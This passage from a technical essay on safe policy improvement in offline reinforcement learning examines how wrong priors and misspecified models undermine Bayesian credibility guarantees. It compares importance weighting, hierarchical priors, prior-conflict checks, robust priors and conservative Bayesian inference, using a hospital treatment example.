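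Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same situation as a posterior over environments that agree on the logged data and differ beyond it. They argue that a policy that will keep learning after deployment should remain able to try uncertain actions and correct its mistakes. This suits a robot that can drop a cup and try again, but a hospital that wants assurance before it changes treatment can't rely on later corrections, because the early mistakes will harm patients.

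The log from the Hamlet Evaluation System had this gap throughout, so it can't show whether the extrapolations by Jia and colleagues are right.

### When the model is wrong

In 2012, Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart extended the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to models that don't include the true environment. Under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates around the parameter value whose predictions are closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. That value may still predict a policy's performance poorly. Even if it predicts performance well, the posterior can be too wide or too narrow.

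For a model with one parameter, let V be the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the best-fitting value and J the variance of its slope there. With n observations, the posterior variance is about 1/(nV), but the variance of the estimate across datasets is J/(nV²). The two variances agree when the model is right, because J then equals V.

Suppose the patients in a log come from families of four who always respond alike, but the model treats all patients as independent. Each family then counts as four observations instead of one, so the posterior standard deviation is half what it should be. A 95% lower credible bound is then above the true value in about 20.5% of large logs, and collecting more families doesn't reduce this rate. A frequentist test that assumed independent patients would have the same problem.

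A wrong model can also put the center of the posterior in the wrong place. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are young and half are old. A new treatment works for 60% of the young and 30% of the old, so giving it to everyone would succeed 45% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline policy. The baseline policy gave the new treatment to 90% of young patients and 10% of old ones, so nine-tenths of the treated patients in the log are young. If the model assumes a single success rate for all patients, the posterior concentrates around 57%. With 1,000 treated patients and 570 successes, the posterior probability that treating everyone is worse than the baseline is about four in a million. With more data this probability tends to zero, even though treating everyone is in fact worse.

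Importance sampling avoids this error because it gives extra weight to the few old patients who received the treatment. The average is then 45%, and computing it doesn't require knowing that age matters.

### The Robins–Ritov example

A Bayesian can fix that model by adding a success rate for each age group. In 1997, James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov described a harder case, with too many groups to estimate each group's rate separately.

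Suppose there are a million types of patient and the log covers 1,000 patients, nearly all of different types. Half the types respond like the young patients above and received the treatment with probability 0.9. The other half respond like the old patients and received it with probability 0.1. The hospital knows each type's treatment probability but not its success rate, and wants to estimate the average success rate if everyone received the treatment.

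The likelihood is a product of two parts, one containing the known treatment probabilities and the other containing the success rates. If the prior makes the success rates independent of the treatment probabilities, the first part cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the posterior, so the posterior for the success rates does not depend on those probabilities.

Suppose the prior gives each type an independent uniform success rate. The average of a million such rates is almost certain to be within 0.001 of one half, and data from 1,000 patients hardly change this. The true average of 0.45 is about 170 prior standard deviations below one half. If the prior instead has a shared, unknown average, the log changes the estimate more, but the estimate is still wrong. Untreated types are expected to resemble treated ones, so the estimate is about 0.57. With 500 treated patients, the posterior probability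 under this prior that the treatment is worse than the baseline is about 0.1%.

The importance-weighted estimate is right on average, with a standard error of about 0.04. Robins and Ritov proved that an estimator must use the known probabilities to be reliable in every environment their example allows. Importance weighting is reliable in all these environments if the probabilities are never too close to zero.

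The economist Christopher Sims replied that the problem is the prior. Across a million types, assuming that success rates and treatment probabilities are independent implies near-certainty that they are almost uncorrelated, even though independence sounds neutral. In the example they are perfectly correlated. A Bayesian who thinks a correlation is possible should allow for it in the prior, and the treatment probabilities then affect the posterior.

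In 2007, Stefan Harmeling and Marc Toussaint built Bayesian estimators for this problem by extending the model of how the data arise. Some of their estimators closely resemble importance weighting. A simple extension for the hospital would assign one success rate to all types with a treatment probability of 0.9 and another to those with 0.1. The resulting estimate is about 0.45 with a standard error of about 0.035, slightly better than importance weighting.

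Sims's reply is convincing for safe policy improvement. Somebody designed the baseline to work well, so its choices probably carry information about which treatments suit which patients. But the Bayesian has to anticipate that connection and model it adequately. Importance weighting doesn't require this, but it needs treatment probabilities that are known and above zero.

### What experiments have shown

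Few experiments measure how often a credibility guarantee fails when its prior is wrong. Petrik and Russell's one-state tests couldn't measure this because the true environments came from the prior itself.

The RiverSwim test is more informative because its uniform prior was clearly wrong. The prior allowed the swimmer to reach any state from any other, although the swimmer can only reach neighboring ones. The robust estimates were never too high in 100 repetitions, but that can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3%. The test also covers only one environment, and the method may have been conservative enough to compensate for the wrong prior.

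Simchowitz and colleagues measured the cost of a wrong prior in reward. They studied Thompson sampling, which acts on draws from the posterior, as Goo and Hong's algorithm does. They proved that using the prior P′ when environments really come from P costs at most

2H² × TV(P, P′) × B

in expected total reward. H is the number of decisions, B is the largest possible difference in average reward between actions, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors assign to any event.

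The proof first shows that the distance between the posteriors, averaged over the data, is at most twice the distance between the priors. Each of the H decisions can therefore change with a probability of at most 2TV on average, and a change can affect the reward from all H decisions, which gives the factor of H². Simchowitz and colleagues constructed priors for which the loss grows this fast. With ten decisions, B = 1 and a distance of 0.01, the upper limit on the loss is 2 out of a possible 10. With 100 decisions, the limit is 200, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 100.

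With a fixed log, the new policy doesn't collect the data, so this feedback doesn't occur. Changing the prior then changes the probability of failure, averaged over environments and datasets, by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two priors. A method with a credibility guarantee under P′ therefore has an average failure rate of at most δ + TV under P. For the hospital's favorable prior and a uniform one, the distance is about 0.54, so the limit is 59%. The actual average is 1.6%, because most values of θ under a uniform prior are either above one half or far from it. Both figures are averages over θ, and the error rate is still 25.2% when θ is just below one half.

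In *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, Aouali (2026) deliberately gave wrong priors to a Bayesian method that learns from a fixed log. The method uses a structured prior, in which related actions share hidden factors. In simulations with up to 1,000 actions, Aouali added errors of up to 2 to the prior's parameters, including means whose true values lay between −1 and 1. Performance fell as the errors grew, but the method still beat one whose prior had the correct means and variances but ignored the connections between actions, especially when there were many actions. Errors in the prior means did more damage than errors in the covariances. The method also did well when the rewards were binary but the model assumed they were normally distributed.

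These results are encouraging for average reward, but they don't measure how often the new policy is worse than a baseline. The errors were also random, while the dangerous errors make a harmful action look good. Aouali leaves formal guarantees under a wrong prior as an open question.

Neural networks make it harder to choose a sensible prior, because nobody has real opinions about the value of an individual network weight. Researchers usually choose a normal distribution for convenience. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) tested this choice in Bayesian deep Q-learning, where a network estimates the value of each action. (This is Pascal van der Vaart, not Kleijn's co-author.) They made the posterior narrower than Bayes' rule allows. If the prior and model were right, this should not improve performance, but it did on four simple video games.

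They found two likely causes. The weights of trained networks had more extreme values than a normal prior expects, and a heavier-tailed Laplace distribution fitted them better. The model also assumed that errors in the networks' value predictions were normally distributed, but the errors failed statistical tests for normality. Laplace priors improved performance with little downside, and priors learned from other tasks improved it further. Their agents collected their own data, and the experiments measured reward. Sharpening the posterior would be a bad remedy for a credibility guarantee, because it raises the lower bound without adding evidence.

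Chatterjee tested the cautious method BCPO in two settings. In a 36-cell grid with about 15,000 logged transitions, the Dirichlet version had an average return of 0.63, against 0.32 for a policy that imitated the log. The second task was to balance a pole on a cart using 3,030 logged transitions, and here Chatterjee replaced the posterior with the disagreement among five neural networks. The cautious method finished at 200.5, compared with 284.1 for a simpler method with no caution and 499.7, close to the maximum, for imitating the log. The networks' disagreement grew as performance fell, which could have served as a warning, but subtracting it from the estimates didn't prevent the loss. Chatterjee didn't vary the prior, so the results don't isolate its effect.

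Fellows and colleagues had better results with a similar approximation. After they calibrated the model's estimated information loss, the true return on simulated robots stayed within the range their posterior predicted. This supports checking a model before trusting its predictions, though a range of simulated returns isn't a bound with a stated δ.

### Learning the prior from related cases

A hierarchical prior treats some of its own features as unknown and estimates them from the data. This fixes the problem in the example with 100 outcomes. Suppose the analyst is unsure whether the Dirichlet parameters should total 100, as before, or only 1, and gives each possibility a 50% probability. Ten deaths in a row are about 44 billion times as probable with the smaller total, because it makes an action more likely to lead repeatedly to the same few states. The posterior mean probability of death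 therefore rises from 10% under the original prior to 91%.

With a structured prior, data on logged actions can also provide some information about unlogged ones. Suppose ten drugs belong to one class. The class's average advantage over the baseline has a prior variance of 3, and each drug's advantage differs from that average with a variance of 1. Before any data, the standard deviation of a drug's advantage is 2. If the hospital learns the exact advantages of nine drugs, the standard deviation for the tenth falls to 1.05. Testing more drugs from the class cannot bring it below 1 without trials of the tenth drug itself. Aouali uses the same kind of structure with many actions, and notes that with an unstructured prior the uncertainty about an unlogged action does not change.

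This approach also assumes that the tenth drug resembles the other nine, and learning the structure takes data. Simchowitz and colleagues considered a series of related tasks, each with its own environment drawn from the same unknown prior. With normally distributed rewards and unknown correlations between actions, the number of tasks their guarantee requires grows with the fourth power of the number of actions, so going from six actions to 12 requires 16 times as many tasks. In their simulation with six actions, a method that spent 5,000 tasks learning the prior's means and correlations ended up competitive with one that knew the true prior. A version that learned only the means leveled off at much lower performance. A hospital with one log and one new treatment has no series of tasks to learn from.

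### Checking for conflict and allowing for error

Another remedy, proposed by George Box in 1980, is to check whether the observed log was plausible under the prior. The analyst calculates the probability, under the prior and model together, of a result at least as surprising as the one observed, and distrusts them if that probability is very small. In the example with 100 outcomes, ten deaths had a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the uniform prior, so the prior fails the check.

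The check is less useful for the favorable prior. That prior expects 16 successes in 20 trials on average, but gives a 13% probability to 12 or fewer. A check at the 5% level flags the prior only when there are nine or fewer successes, and the hospital would then keep the old action anyway. The check therefore prevents none of the mistaken adoptions. No check of this kind can find an error in the prior for an unlogged action, because the log contains no data that could conflict with that prior.

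A more cautious approach is to require a low probability of failure under every prior in a chosen class. The class can't include all priors, or the hospital would always keep its baseline. James Berger and Mark Berliner studied a class in which most of the weight, say 90%, follows the stated prior and the remaining 10% can be distributed in any way. The worst case puts that 10% on the harmful environment that best explains the data, which in the 20-trial example has a success rate just below one half.

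The table compares the remedies for three priors, including the optimistic prior equivalent to 30 successes in 40 earlier trials. Each cell gives the number of successes needed for adoption and the error rate when the true success rate is just below one half. Under the conflict-check remedy, the hospital keeps the old action whenever the check finds a conflict.

| Prior | No remedy | Conflict check | 10% of the weight left free |
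|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 14 (5.8%) | 14 (5.8%) | 15 (2.1%) |
| Favorable, mean 80% | 12 (25.2%) | 12 (25.2%) | 15 (2.1%) |
| Optimistic, 30 successes in 40 | 7 (94%) | 11 (41%) | 14 (5.8%) |

Leaving 10% of the weight free removes most of the damage from both bad priors, but it also makes the hospital miss more improvements. With the favorable prior and a treatment that works 70% of the time, the hospital adopts the treatment in 89% of logs when no weight is left free and in only 42% when 10% is.

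If the hospital leaves half of the weight free, it also gets a coverage guarantee. Let m(D) be the probability that the stated prior gave to the dataset. If the worst-case posterior probability of failure is at most δ, then for every environment M in which the returned policy fails,

P(D | M) ≤ m(D) × δ/(1 − δ)

Suppose half of the prior's weight can go on any environment, and the method adopts a policy only if the posterior probability of failure is at most δ wherever that half goes. If a dataset D leads to failure in an environment M, its probability in M can then be at most m(D) · δ/(1 − δ), where m(D) is its probability under the stated prior. Otherwise, putting the free half on M would push the posterior probability of failure above δ. Summing over all the datasets that lead to failure in M gives a failure rate of at most δ/(1 − δ), because their m(D) values add up to at most 1. For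 δ = 0.05, the limit is 5.3% in every environment the model allows, however bad the stated prior is. However, with a uniform prior, the hospital needs 17 successes instead of 14, and it adopts the treatment that works 70% of the time in only 11% of logs. Finding the worst environment may also be very hard in a large Markov decision process.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Reliability engineers developed a related method for systems such as those that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and others call it conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer states only a few beliefs that seem defensible, and the method finds the most pessimistic answer that any prior consistent with those beliefs can give.

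Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands. It then handles 1,000 demands without a failure. The engineer wants to know the probability that the system fails more than once in 1,000 demands. In the worst case, the 90% sits exactly at one in 10,000 and the other 10% just above one in 1,000, which gives

0.1 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ / (0.1 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) = 4.3%

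The failure-free run has reduced the engineer's doubt from 10% to 4.3% without a full prior. This reduction requires the two thresholds to differ. If the engineer's only belief were 90% confidence in a limit of one in 1,000, the worst-case doubt about that same limit would stay at 10% after any number of successes.

Policy improvement is less suited to this method because its data are usually mixed. Suppose the hospital specifies only that θ has a 50% chance of being between 0.6 and 0.8. After 15 successes in 20 trials, the worst-case probability of failure is 16.5%, and it takes 19 successes to bring it below 5%. With 120 successes in 200 trials, the worst case is almost 100%, even though an exact test would reject a success rate of 0.5 with a p-value of about 0.3%. This happens because the most pessimistic prior puts all of the 50% probability for that range at 0.8, which fits the data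 much worse than 0.5 does. The hospital can exclude such priors by requiring a smooth distribution, but then it has to defend that requirement too.

Caution about the prior can stop a hospital from adopting a treatment that does not appear in its log. If the hospital leaves 10% of the prior's weight free, all of that 10% can go on environments where the untried treatment is harmful, and the log contains no evidence against them. The worst-case probability of failure is then at least 10%, so with δ = 0.05 the hospital keeps its baseline. SPIBB also keeps the baseline for any action with too few examples in the log, but it does not use a prior.
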